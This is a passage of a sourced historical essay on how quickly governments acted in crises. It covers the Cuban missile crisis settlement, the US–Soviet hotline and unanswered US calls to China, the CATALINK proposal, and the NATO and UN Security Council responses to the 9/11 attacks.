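Castro learned of the withdrawal only when Khrushchev announced it. He issued five demands and refused to admit UN inspectors unless the United States let inspectors into the camps where Cuban exiles trained, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). U Thant flew to Havana to seek his consent, and Kennedy suspended the quarantine for the visit, but Castro still refused.

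Khrushchev then sent Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Presidium, to Havana for talks that ran from 3 to 12 November. Mikoyan had to persuade Castro to accept inspection and give up weapons that Moscow had promised him, while keeping Cuba as an ally. These weapons included Il-28 bombers, which the Americans wanted removed along with the missiles. Mikoyan also concluded that Moscow should not give Cuba the nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons it had secretly brought to the island.

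Without Castro's consent, the two governments had to check the withdrawal from outside Cuba. Soviet crews uncovered missiles on the decks of departing ships so American forces could see and photograph them. According to the State Department, the quarantine continued until the Soviets agreed to remove the bombers. Kennedy lifted it on 20 November, 23 days after Khrushchev accepted the terms.

The American promise not to invade Cuba never became a formal agreement and rested on the President's statements. The two leaders had agreed in principle in a few days, but their representatives then negotiated in New York for ten weeks, from 29 October 1962 until 7 January 1963, without agreeing on the wording. The historian Raymond Garthoff recounts these negotiations in the same bulletin as Fursenko and Naftali.

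Withdrawing the Jupiters took longest. American officials could not tell Turkey about the trade, so they presented the withdrawal as a modernisation of NATO's forces in which submarines with Polaris missiles would replace the Jupiters. They also removed the Jupiters in Italy, which had not come up in the meeting with Dobrynin, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. According to the National Security Archive (2023), Turkey's foreign minister announced his government's acceptance in January, but the Turkish military had the final say and was reluctant. An American general negotiated with its commanders from 10 to 13 March, and Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid. A Polaris submarine arrived at the Turkish port of Izmir on 14 April, and crews began dismantling the missiles the next day.

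The last Jupiter missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, 178 days after Khrushchev accepted the terms (McNamara, 1963, *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). The final warhead was due to leave that Saturday, exactly six months after Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy's estimate of four to five months was slightly short. Khrushchev could wait because the Jupiters were not the urgent danger. A bargain that required both sides to finish within days would have failed, however quickly they agreed to it.

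### What secrecy cost afterwards

Secrecy let Kennedy make the offer, but it also led to a false account of why the crisis had ended. Kennedy told former president Harry Truman that he had rejected the Soviet demand over Turkey, and he also misled Dwight Eisenhower. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how Kennedy secretly edited a magazine article that accused his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, of wanting a "Munich", meaning a surrender to threats. Stevenson had been the first adviser to urge Kennedy to consider a missile trade.

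Khrushchev also misled his allies. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that he had dropped the demand about Turkey. Castro learned of the trade only in the spring of 1963, when he was visiting Moscow and Khrushchev accidentally read him a passage about it from a document. The discovery confirmed Castro's belief that the Soviet Union had used Cuba as a bargaining chip.

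American officials who studied the crisis drew the wrong lesson. About two weeks after Khrushchev's acceptance, a Pentagon office that knew nothing of the trade completed a long report on the lessons of the crisis. It credited the outcome to American decisiveness and the threat of serious military action. According to the National Security Archive, this became the leading official lesson in Washington, and the President's surviving advisers kept the trade secret for more than 25 years. Officials who relied on the report would have expected a rival to yield to a deadline and a threat, without knowing that the President had also offered a concession.

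## Hotlines between rival governments

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 took more than eleven hours to reach the White House. Ten months later the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline, a permanent link reserved for emergencies. It could carry a message between their capitals in minutes. The United States later agreed to similar links with China, but Chinese officials have refused or ignored American calls in several crises.

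### Building the Washington–Moscow link

Before the missile crisis, both governments had proposed better communications between leaders. The United States put the idea into a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962 and the Soviet Union did the same in July, but Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament programme. On 12 December, after the crisis, the United States proposed a link that the two sides could agree on separately. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, dates the Soviet acceptance to 5 April 1963. On 20 June the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) to set up the link, which opened on 30 August.

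The two sides took 190 days to agree after the American proposal, and installing the link took another 71. It took this long even though both already wanted the link and the technology was ordinary, so governments that wait for a crisis before building one will probably not have it in time.

Under the memorandum, a telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for it from Moscow to Helsinki, and they shared the cost of the rest. Operators typed on teleprinters. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the famous red telephone never existed. Each government wrote in its own language, so the Americans sent four sets of English-language machines to Moscow and received four Russian ones.

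The two governments also needed to encrypt the line without revealing their own ciphers to each other. The Soviet Union bought encoding machines from the United States. Each side prepared tapes holding the keys for its own messages and gave them to the other side's embassy in its own capital. Operators then exchanged test messages around the clock to check that the line worked. Washington's first test message was the typists' sentence about a quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the English alphabet.

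A telephone would have been faster still, but it would have pushed each leader to respond immediately, through an interpreter, to words he had heard only once. A typed message gives the recipient an exact text to translate and show to advisers, and the sender can reconsider a phrase before sending it. Both sides also have the same record, which Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin did not have after their meeting.

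### The war of June 1967

The line carried only tests and routine traffic for almost four years. On 5 June 1967 war broke out between Israel, backed by the United States, and Arab states backed by the Soviet Union. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message that morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days. The declassified copies show when staff sent, received and translated the messages. In seven cases from 6 to 10 June, Kosygin's words took 8 to 43 minutes to reach Johnson from the Moscow terminal, including a quick translation.

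Replies could take far longer. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson suggested that both governments support a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. In Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador who was in the White House Situation Room, recalled that the Soviet delegate at the UN had meanwhile accepted a simple ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson said Washington would probably have agreed to the version with a withdrawal, but Johnson's advisers decided to take advantage of the delegate's concession. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that Kosygin's answer reached Johnson eight minutes after it left Moscow. The Soviet Union lost the better terms because its leaders were slow to decide and had not coordinated with their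 delegate.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet sent aircraft to defend it, and the Soviets could have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt. Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptian president. Thompson thought this was exactly the right use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

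The documents reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* make the episode look less impressive. Moscow received the message at 11:24 a.m. Washington time, 69 minutes after a State Department official had telephoned the same explanation to the Soviet embassy and 44 minutes after the fleet had recalled its strike aircraft. The explanation also omitted that the fleet's commander had authorised his pilots to use force to protect the ship. A hotline delivers a government's account quickly, but the recipient still has to judge whether it is true.

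The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israeli troops were advancing in Syria. Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military", unless Israel stopped within the next few hours. Thompson checked the Russian original to confirm that it included the word "military", which he could not have done with a spoken threat.

| Kosygin's message sent | Johnson receives it | Johnson approves his reply | Reply sent |
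|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. | 9:39 a.m. |
| 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 10:50 a.m. | 10:58 a.m. |
| 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 11:54 a.m. | 11:58 a.m. |

Moscow received the last reply at 11:59 a.m. Johnson and Kosygin had completed three exchanges in 3 hours and 11 minutes, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had averaged one every 29 hours. Johnson and his advisers spent 81 minutes of that time settling their replies, and transmitting and translating the Soviet messages took 50. Kosygin sent his second message only five minutes after Johnson's first reply, so either the two messages crossed or Kosygin answered with hardly any discussion.

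Kosygin's threat changed what the Americans did. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, an account of the meeting by CIA director Richard Helms, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left early to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Johnson sent a calm reply over the hotline to reassure Kosygin, but also ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the turn to Moscow immediately.

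It is harder to credit the hotline with ending the crisis. As Miller points out, Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Johnson's advisers learned from the televised proceedings of the UN Security Council that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, and then used the hotline to tell Kosygin.

### The war of October 1973

Six years later Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers again supported opposite sides. They arranged a ceasefire through the UN on 22 October, but Israeli forces continued to advance and trapped an Egyptian army. On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline. His message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., and President Richard Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m.

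The answer came quickly but did not stop the fighting. Nixon wrote that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, and he promised to insist that Israel respect it. Yet documents in *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) show that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had given Israel what Burr calls a virtual green light to violate the ceasefire.

Brezhnev's most alarming letter of the war reached Washington through Dobrynin and Kissinger, rather than the hotline, at 10 p.m. on 24 October, according to the file that holds the letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send forces to Egypt together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. The United States responded that night by raising the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces. Even for a message this urgent,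 an ambassador's telephone and direct access to the secretary of state were fast enough.

In the later *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon answered a request to let food and medical supplies through to the trapped Egyptian army. He could promise only to raise it with Israel and to try to respond by late that afternoon. The superpowers could reach each other in minutes, but each had to persuade its ally before they could settle anything.

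### Upgrades and messages written in advance

Static and bad weather sometimes disabled the early line, according to TIME's *Untangling the Hot Line*. In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into full service only in January 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which replaced the teleprinters by 1986. Email followed in 2008. By 2013 the link also had a telephone, a White House spokeswoman said in an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

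*Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (Drennon, 1977), a Pentagon paper for the President's national security adviser, described how the American end of the hotline worked. The President approved a text, either directly or through a senior official, and the White House passed it to the Pentagon. The duty officer there called back to confirm that the text was genuine and had presidential approval. Operators could send a message of two or three sentences to Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming message had usually taken about ten minutes.

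The most inventive change was to agree on messages in advance. Under a protocol that took effect in March 1977, either side could send a code word with a number for one of six emergencies, and the recipient would look up the full text. One number was for reporting that warning systems had detected unidentified objects and requesting urgent clarification. Another was for warning that a missile without a nuclear warhead had gone off course and might leave the sender's territory. The recipient had already promised to send whatever relevant information it had. Drafting and negotiating messages before an emergency saves more time than a faster circuit, but it works only for situations that somebody has foreseen.

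In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock, exchange the notifications that arms control treaties require, and can contact each other without involving heads of state. Leaders rarely used the hotline because it was reserved for emergencies. The centres gave officials a reason to communicate every day. Miller groups them with the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which lets the two navies sort out a collision or a near miss before their leaders get involved.

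### American calls that China did not answer

American officials considered a hotline to Beijing as early as March 1971, when one predicted that the Chinese could easily accept it. The two governments agreed on a link between their leaders in April 1998. The link failed its first serious test in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.

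On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. American diplomats and officers telephoned their Chinese counterparts, but nobody answered for hours, even though the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, already knew senior Chinese officers from his time as the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific. China held the crew for eleven days, until Prueher delivered a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

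The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in February 2008, and the ministers first used it that April. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak substantively again until 16 April 2024, more than fourteen months later.

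Chinese officials have given their reasons in public. Five days after the balloon incident, defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. After the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks, and another ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, said that communication required sincerity. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defence Minister Li Shangfu argued that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

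American officials treat a call as a safety measure that both sides need most when relations are worst. In these Chinese statements, a conversation is something the other government has to earn by its conduct. Answering at once would give up a means of pressure, and it might suggest that China accepts American patrols near its coast as normal as long as the two militaries manage the accidents. A Chinese official therefore has reason to see answering as a concession, even if the caller offers an apology.

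Officers may also stay silent simply because it is risky to say anything to a foreign government before they know their leadership's position. That could explain the first hours after the 2001 collision, when the facts were unclear, but it does not explain 2023, when the ministry openly refused the call and later defended the refusal.

China accepts hotlines in principle. Miller lists Chinese agreements with Russia, South Korea, India, Vietnam, Taiwan and Japan, although the line with India still seemed to be pending in 2020, ten years after the first reports of an agreement. Egilsson (2006) argues in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than usefulness in a crisis. If he is right, a signed agreement is weak evidence that either side will answer. That would also apply to the AI incident channel that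 Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026.

### What a faster line can shorten

A hotline almost eliminates transmission time. It can also save officials hours of finding the right person, since the 1963 memorandum required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It also solves the authentication problem that arose when Kennedy's advisers took Feklisov to be speaking for Khrushchev. At the start of the 1967 exchanges, the Soviets still asked more than once whether Johnson would be at the American terminal in person.

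The time leaders need to decide limits the benefit of faster delivery. If two governments each take 12 hours over a letter and every letter spends 12 hours in transit, they can complete three exchanges in six days. If delivery takes 17 minutes, as it did for Kosygin's threat, they can complete almost six. Making transmission about 42 times faster therefore does not quite double the number of exchanges. To gain more, the governments would have to decide faster, as Johnson and Kosygin did on 10 June, or settle some answers beforehand, as in the 1976 protocol.

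A fast link does not help if the recipient does not want to talk, and a willing leader may lack the authority to commit an ally, a legislature or an army in the field. Leaders can also use a hotline to threaten. Kissinger wrote that during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". President Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

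Most of the evidence on whether hotlines reduce escalation comes from individual crises. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon's 2017 study of the 1967 war, cited by Miller, found that Moscow did not use the hotline in the tense weeks before the fighting. They took this as a sign that Moscow was not interested in preventing the war. They also found that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because hotline messages travelled faster than reports of the meeting. A 2014 Chatham House study concluded that governments cannot readily rely on a hotline to prevent inadvertent escalation, because it works only if each side trusts the other to want a way out of the crisis.

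Leaders save the hotline for the most dangerous moments, so its use would coincide with escalation even if it helped. Comparing crises with and without hotline messages therefore would not show whether hotlines help. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a hotline can correct a specific misunderstanding between leaders who both want to avoid war. The message about the Liberty is the best example, even though it arrived late.

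### A line for more than two governments

Existing hotlines have technical weaknesses too. The strategist Desmond Ball warned in 1991 that the Washington–Moscow link would not survive a nuclear exchange, when the two governments would need it to stop the war. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, some pairs of nuclear-armed states have no direct line, and no hotline connects several of them at once.

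CATALINK is the institute's proposal for a shared system. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) described an early form of it. A leader would type a message on a simple device called the Puck, and a second component, the Broker, would route it through whatever networks were still working. One of these would be a permanent mesh network whose stations can relay messages for each other over several radio frequencies, so losing one station or frequency would not cut the connection. The designers expect messages to arrive within minutes.

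Rivals also need to be confident that the system contains no hidden means of spying. The designers want to publish the code, keep it short enough for users to check every line, and prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as designed. Each state would build its own devices using suppliers it trusts. This extends the principle of the 1963 key tapes, which let each side use a shared line without relying on the other's secrets.

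CATALINK could help in a crisis among three or four nuclear powers, where separate bilateral calls would take time and might give each government a different account. It would help less with refusals like those of 1999 and 2023, since a leader can ignore a Puck as easily as a telephone. The Institute for Security and Technology plans to have governments practise using the system together before they need it, which might make answering more routine. *The CATALINK Brief*, the institute's 2026 paper, says the project has political and financial support from the Swiss and German foreign ministries. The project needs most nuclear-armed states to take part, and the institute was still looking for state supporters in April 2026.

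## Collective action in the weeks after September 11

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon near Washington. Within 31 hours NATO and the UN Security Council had both unanimously backed the United States. Each body's ambassadors could meet in one room, so neither needed a hotline. They spent almost all the time finding words that every government would accept. NATO then took weeks to act on those words, and the United Nations took years.

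### NATO's decision of 12 September

Under Article 5 of the Washington Treaty, which founded NATO in 1949, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. Before September 11, the allies had never invoked it, and during the Cold War they had expected to need it against a Soviet attack on Western Europe. NATO decides by consensus, so any of its 19 members could have blocked its use. Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador to NATO, recalls in *NATO on 9/11* (2024) that the allies often debated important decisions for weeks or months.

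Edgar Buckley, NATO's assistant secretary general for defence planning and operations, later described how his staff wrote the text. On the evening of the attacks he heard the Canadian ambassador, David Wright, tell Burns, "Hell, this is an Alliance. We've got Article 5." No government had sent instructions, and NATO had hardly discussed terrorism before. But NATO's staff drafts its documents, so Buckley could start without waiting for a government's proposal.

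Buckley and his colleagues first had to decide whether an airliner could be a weapon, and concluded that the hijackers had used the planes as missiles. To distinguish these attacks from the terrorism that Britain, Spain and Turkey had faced for years, they chose two criteria, the scale of an attack and whether it was directed from abroad. Buckley then asked Steve Sturm, his head of defence policy, to search the documents of NATO's 1999 Washington summit for passages to reuse, because allies agree more easily to language they have already accepted.

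That language had been hard to negotiate. *Musketéreden* (Faurby 2015), a Danish study based partly on interviews with participants, explains that in 1999 the United States wanted to make counter-terrorism an explicit NATO task, while France and Germany opposed a central role for the alliance. The summit documents were a compromise, and Buckley avoided reopening the argument by quoting them. Sturm had a draft ready in about an hour.

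The times below combine Buckley's and Faurby's accounts. The first plane hit at 8:46 a.m. in New York, which was 2:46 p.m. in Brussels.

| Brussels time | Step | Time since the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September, 7:30 a.m. | Buckley hands the draft to the secretary general, Lord Robertson | 16 h 44 min |
| 10:00 a.m. | The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, meets | 19 h 14 min |
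| 3:00 p.m. | The Council reconvenes | 24 h 14 min |
| 9:20 p.m. | The Council adopts the text | 30 h 34 min |

Robertson sent the draft straight to the Americans. Burns recommended it, and Secretary of State Colin Powell quickly authorised him to support it. Buckley remembers President George W. Bush's approval arriving before the Council met. Faurby's timeline puts the approval at least half an hour into the meeting, because Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, returned Burns's call at 4:30 a.m. in Washington, or 10:30 a.m. in Brussels.

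The statement's wording hardly changed after Buckley delivered it, and NATO issued it less than 16 hours after it left his office. Most of that time passed after the Council first met, while governments consulted ministers, lawyers and parliaments. Denmark's ambassador expected his government to agree but could not formally say so until a parliamentary committee met at about 8 p.m., and the Dutch were the last to answer.

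NATO later said the decision came less than 24 hours after the attacks, and Burns says it came after about 18. Both figures are too low. Burns's figure would fit the morning of the 12th, before the decision, when he recalls telephoning the other missions and hearing that all of them were with the United States.

### How strongly the allies objected

Buckley describes the objections as modest. Almost every delegation was ready to approve the draft, but a small group, which he does not name, asked what invoking Article 5 would commit them to. They wanted each ally to decide for itself what action was necessary, and they wanted no collective military action without a further Council decision.

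Robertson (2011) recalls a more difficult day in *Being NATO's Secretary General on 9/11*. His predecessor, Javier Solana, had advised him never to take a proposal to the Council unless he knew the answer was already "yes" or at worst "maybe". Robertson ignored the advice and then spent the afternoon in "fraught, nerve-racking" telephone conversations, one of them with an entire cabinet over a foreign minister's mobile phone.

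Faurby identifies Belgium and the Netherlands as the main doubters. Belgium had a divided coalition of six parties, and its foreign minister said publicly that the attack was not a declaration of war. Dutch ministers were unsure where the attack had come from, what role the UN should have and what their constitution required. Robertson telephoned the British prime minister, Tony Blair, who pressed his Dutch counterpart to decide. France accepted the text but indicated that it did not necessarily feel bound by the legal adviser's reading. A newspaper also reported that Norway had doubts, and several later authors repeated the claim. Norway's foreign minister told Robertson that the report was based on a translation error, and Faurby found nothing to confirm the report.

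Some of Faurby's sources are anonymous diplomats, but his account matches Robertson's and explains why the Council needed until 9:20 p.m. Burns's memory of universal support that morning is harder to accept because, according to Faurby, the Danish delegation had no warning of the proposal and its report surprised the foreign ministry in Copenhagen.

### The "if" clause and the choice of contribution

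On 12 September nobody could yet prove who had organised the attacks, so Buckley's team made the decision conditional. The allies would treat the attack as falling under Article 5 "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". This let governments agree that evening without judging any evidence.

Robertson and several ambassadors feared that agreement would be harder once the shock had faded, so they worded the clause to let American evidence complete the invocation without a second vote. Belgium objected two days later that the Council still had to assess the evidence and decide again. The clause did not specify what would count as proof, and Washington became less willing to provide it. Powell had promised a public document, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that publishing evidence would set an awkward precedent.

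American officials briefed the Council on 2 October. The main briefing lasted 40 minutes, and some attendees thought it fell short of unequivocal proof. Belgium again asked for a formal decision, and the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted time to reflect. Most allies refused to delay, and Robertson announced the same day that Article 5 applied. The "if" clause had allowed the allies to postpone the dispute for twenty days. By then, refusing would have meant withdrawing support they had already declared in public.

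The other difficulty was deciding what each ally would have to do. NATO's legal adviser, Baldwin De Vidts, addressed this in a memorandum while the Council was adjourned. He wrote that each ally would judge for itself what to contribute, although its action should suit the scale of the attack, the country's means and what was needed to restore security, and that collective action would require further consultation. The adopted statement, published by NATO, accordingly refers to each ally "taking such action as it deems necessary".

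This freedom came from the 1949 treaty. Business Insider's *NATO is still living with the consequences of a historic decision* explains that the treaty did not specify what kind of help the allies would give because the United States was wary of an automatic military commitment. This flexibility made it easier for the allies to support the United States in 2001.

Other governments also used existing treaties. The United States and Australia agreed on 14 September that their mutual defence treaty applied, and the Organization of American States invoked the 1947 Rio Treaty on 19 September. *International Organizations Respond to Sept. 11 Attacks* (2001), a list by the US government's International Information Programs, includes both actions. Apart from an emergency swap line between the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, nearly everything on the list is a declaration, a pledge or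 a call for others to act.

### What the allies then did

On 3 October the United States gave NATO a list of eight requests, and the Council agreed to them the next day. As NATO (2001) announced, the allies would:

- share more intelligence
- help states that faced threats because they supported the campaign
- protect American and allied facilities on their territory
- replace forces that the United States needed elsewhere
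- give blanket clearance for military overflights
- open their ports and airfields.

NATO was also ready to send ships to the eastern Mediterranean and deploy its radar planes. None of these measures required a large allied force.

How quickly decisions were carried out depended on who controlled the planes and ships. The Council decided on 8 October to send five radar planes from their base in Germany to Oklahoma, where they were operational four days later. They patrolled American airspace so that the United States could move its own planes towards Afghanistan. Denmark needed a vote in parliament on 25 October before it could send a ship to the Mediterranean, and the ship sailed on 12 November. There was no reason to hurry, however, because the force it was joining was not due to take over until December.

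The war in Afghanistan began on 7 October under American command, with British participation. Vice President Dick Cheney telephoned Robertson shortly beforehand, but nobody approached the Council directly. A Danish diplomat called it "the day when the telephone did not ring". Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz had already told allied ministers on 26 September that he did not foresee a need for collective action. Washington could get what it most wanted from individual governments. The White House's *America Responds to Terrorism* (2001) lists overflight and landing rights from 27 countries, which the United States had secured in September, before NATO agreed to blanket clearances.

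Faurby gives several reasons why the United States kept NATO out. The Pentagon thought that it had enough forces and that integrating others would slow it down. During the Kosovo war of 1999, allies had argued over bombing targets, and details had leaked to the press. Doubts that some governments voiced after 12 September reinforced this scepticism. Buckley thinks the United States fundamentally misjudged the alliance. Rice later wrote that she wished the administration had done better, but noted that most allies could not have moved their forces quickly.

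The invocation was therefore fast partly because little depended on it. It gave the United States political support, but Washington was not waiting for NATO before acting, so the dispute over evidence did not delay any military operation. If the allies had needed to agree on troop numbers and a chain of command on 12 September, settling the Belgian and Dutch doubts alone would probably have taken far longer than a day.

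### Two Security Council resolutions

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto its resolutions. It met in New York at noon on 12 September and finished at 12:42 p.m., more than two and a half hours before NATO's decision. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001), members broke with tradition by standing to adopt Resolution 1368 unanimously.

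Resolution 1368 condemned the attacks, called on states to help bring those responsible to justice and expressed the Council's readiness to take "all necessary steps", but it imposed no specific duty on anyone. Its most important phrase was in the preamble, where the Council recognised the right of self-defence without naming an attacker or a country in which that right could be used. Like NATO, the Council avoided the question of responsibility. Even so, Norway's foreign minister told the Council in November that the resolution had triggered the right to self-defence and that the campaign in Afghanistan was an exercise of it (United Nations, 2001).

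Resolution 1373 was much more demanding. The United States proposed it on Wednesday 26 September, according to PBS NewsHour's *United Nations Calls on World to Crack Down on Terrorism* (2001), and the Council adopted it on Friday night in a meeting that lasted three minutes. Members had evidently settled the text beforehand. They acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to give binding orders. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds "without delay" and deny them safe haven. States had 90 days to report on their progress to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee.

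The drafters could write Resolution 1373 in two days only because they reused existing texts. They took much of the wording on financing from a convention that the UN General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. Szasz (2002) notes in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* that they also copied the reporting committee from earlier sanctions resolutions. The convention bound only states that ratified it, and the United States had not done so when it proposed the resolution. It ratified the convention on 26 June 2002, nine months after the Council had imposed similar duties on every state.

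The drafters of Resolution 1373 also left out a definition of terrorism. According to *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2003), the sponsors wanted a text that would pass quickly, and General Assembly negotiations on a comprehensive convention had stalled over the definition. Tunisia's delegate, for example, warned in October 2002 against confusing terrorism with a people's legitimate struggle against foreign occupation. Without a definition, governments that disagreed about such struggles could vote for the same text, and each could then decide whose money to freeze.

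### Why Russia and China voted in favour

Only five months before the attacks, Chinese officials left American calls unanswered after the collision near Hainan. On 12 September, China's ambassador to the UN, Wang Yingfan, described the attacks as a challenge to the whole international community, and Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, expressed solidarity with the United States. Both countries offered to share information, and Russia opened its airspace to humanitarian flights.

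Russia and China both saw a connection between al-Qaeda and their own enemies, and al-Qaeda was not acting for one rival power against another. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya. According to RFE/RL, even before the attacks Moscow had sought American understanding for its actions there and support against the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda. In November 2001 China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told the UN Security Council that separatists in Xinjiang had received training and money from international terrorist groups, and that other states should fight the separatists too.

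These statements do not prove why the two governments voted as they did, but a resolution against terrorism that left the term undefined clearly suited them. They still disagreed with the West despite the shared language. Russia later proposed a list of suspects who would be subject to extradition, after denouncing Western countries for giving asylum to Chechen leaders, according to OODA Loop's *Russia Introduces Terror Resolution*.

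The resolution also required rivals to give up very little. Russia would have gained no strategic advantage over the United States by failing to freeze a terrorist's bank account, unlike a country that secretly broke the AI pause in Gan's example. The three powers could therefore agree without first arranging to inspect each other. They would need to arrange inspections before agreeing to limit their own military or technological strength, even if the danger threatened them all equally.

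### From adoption to compliance

The first reports were due on 27 December 2001. In January the committee's chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said that 117 of the UN's 189 members had reported. He considered this an extremely good response, since the UN normally expected about half to answer such requests. The total reached 160 by late June, as Aita (2002) reported in *Record Number of Nations Respond to Counter-Terrorism Efforts*. By October it was 174, and seven of the sixteen states that had not reported had made no written contact. Three states had still not reported in April 2003, eighteen months after the Council adopted the resolution.

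A report showed only what a government said it had done or planned. Many states first had to pass new laws, and some lacked the lawyers and financial regulators to apply them. Greenstock told the Council his committee would not declare any state fully compliant, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Considers Terrorists Threats to International Peace, Security* (2002). It was not until April 2003 that the committee began to discuss whether to look beyond written reports at what states were actually doing. Twenty years after the resolution, the United Nations was still helping states to implement it.

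Ratifications of the twelve UN treaties and protocols on terrorism are a firmer measure. Before the attacks, only Botswana and Britain had joined all twelve. The number rose to 24 by October 2002 and 31 by April 2003, but most states had still not joined them all. Partial compliance was a serious weakness because terrorists could move their money to whichever country had the weakest controls. Greenstock warned in January 2002 that protecting 95% of the world's territory would not be enough if terrorists could use the rest.

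### Whether the Council may legislate

States normally acquire new legal duties by consenting to a treaty. With Resolution 1373, the fifteen governments on the Security Council imposed duties on all the others in two days. Some states complained that the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, should have considered the resolution. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes a Costa Rican delegate as saying that the Council had, for the first time in history, legislated for the rest of the international community.

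The Council had given binding orders before. But Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that its earlier measures, such as the tribunals it set up to try war crimes, were always linked to a conflict in a particular place. Resolution 1373 applied to terrorism everywhere. It fits Talmon's definition of international legislation, quoted in *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, which is based on "general and abstract" obligations that cover an indefinite number of cases and usually have no time limit.

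Greenstock replied that the threat existed that day and the Council had to act quickly. The treaty record supports him, since the convention on financing was almost two years old and even the United States, which supported it, had not ratified it. But urgency is a better argument for temporary orders than for permanent ones. The Council could have limited Resolution 1373 to a year or two while the General Assembly negotiated a replacement, but it set no end date.

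The Council used the same method in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. More governments objected that time, including India, Pakistan and Mexico. In *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, Wang (2025) finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade, and argues that changes in international politics have made it impossible for the Council to expand its power to legislate.

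## How central bank swap lines work and how fast they were opened

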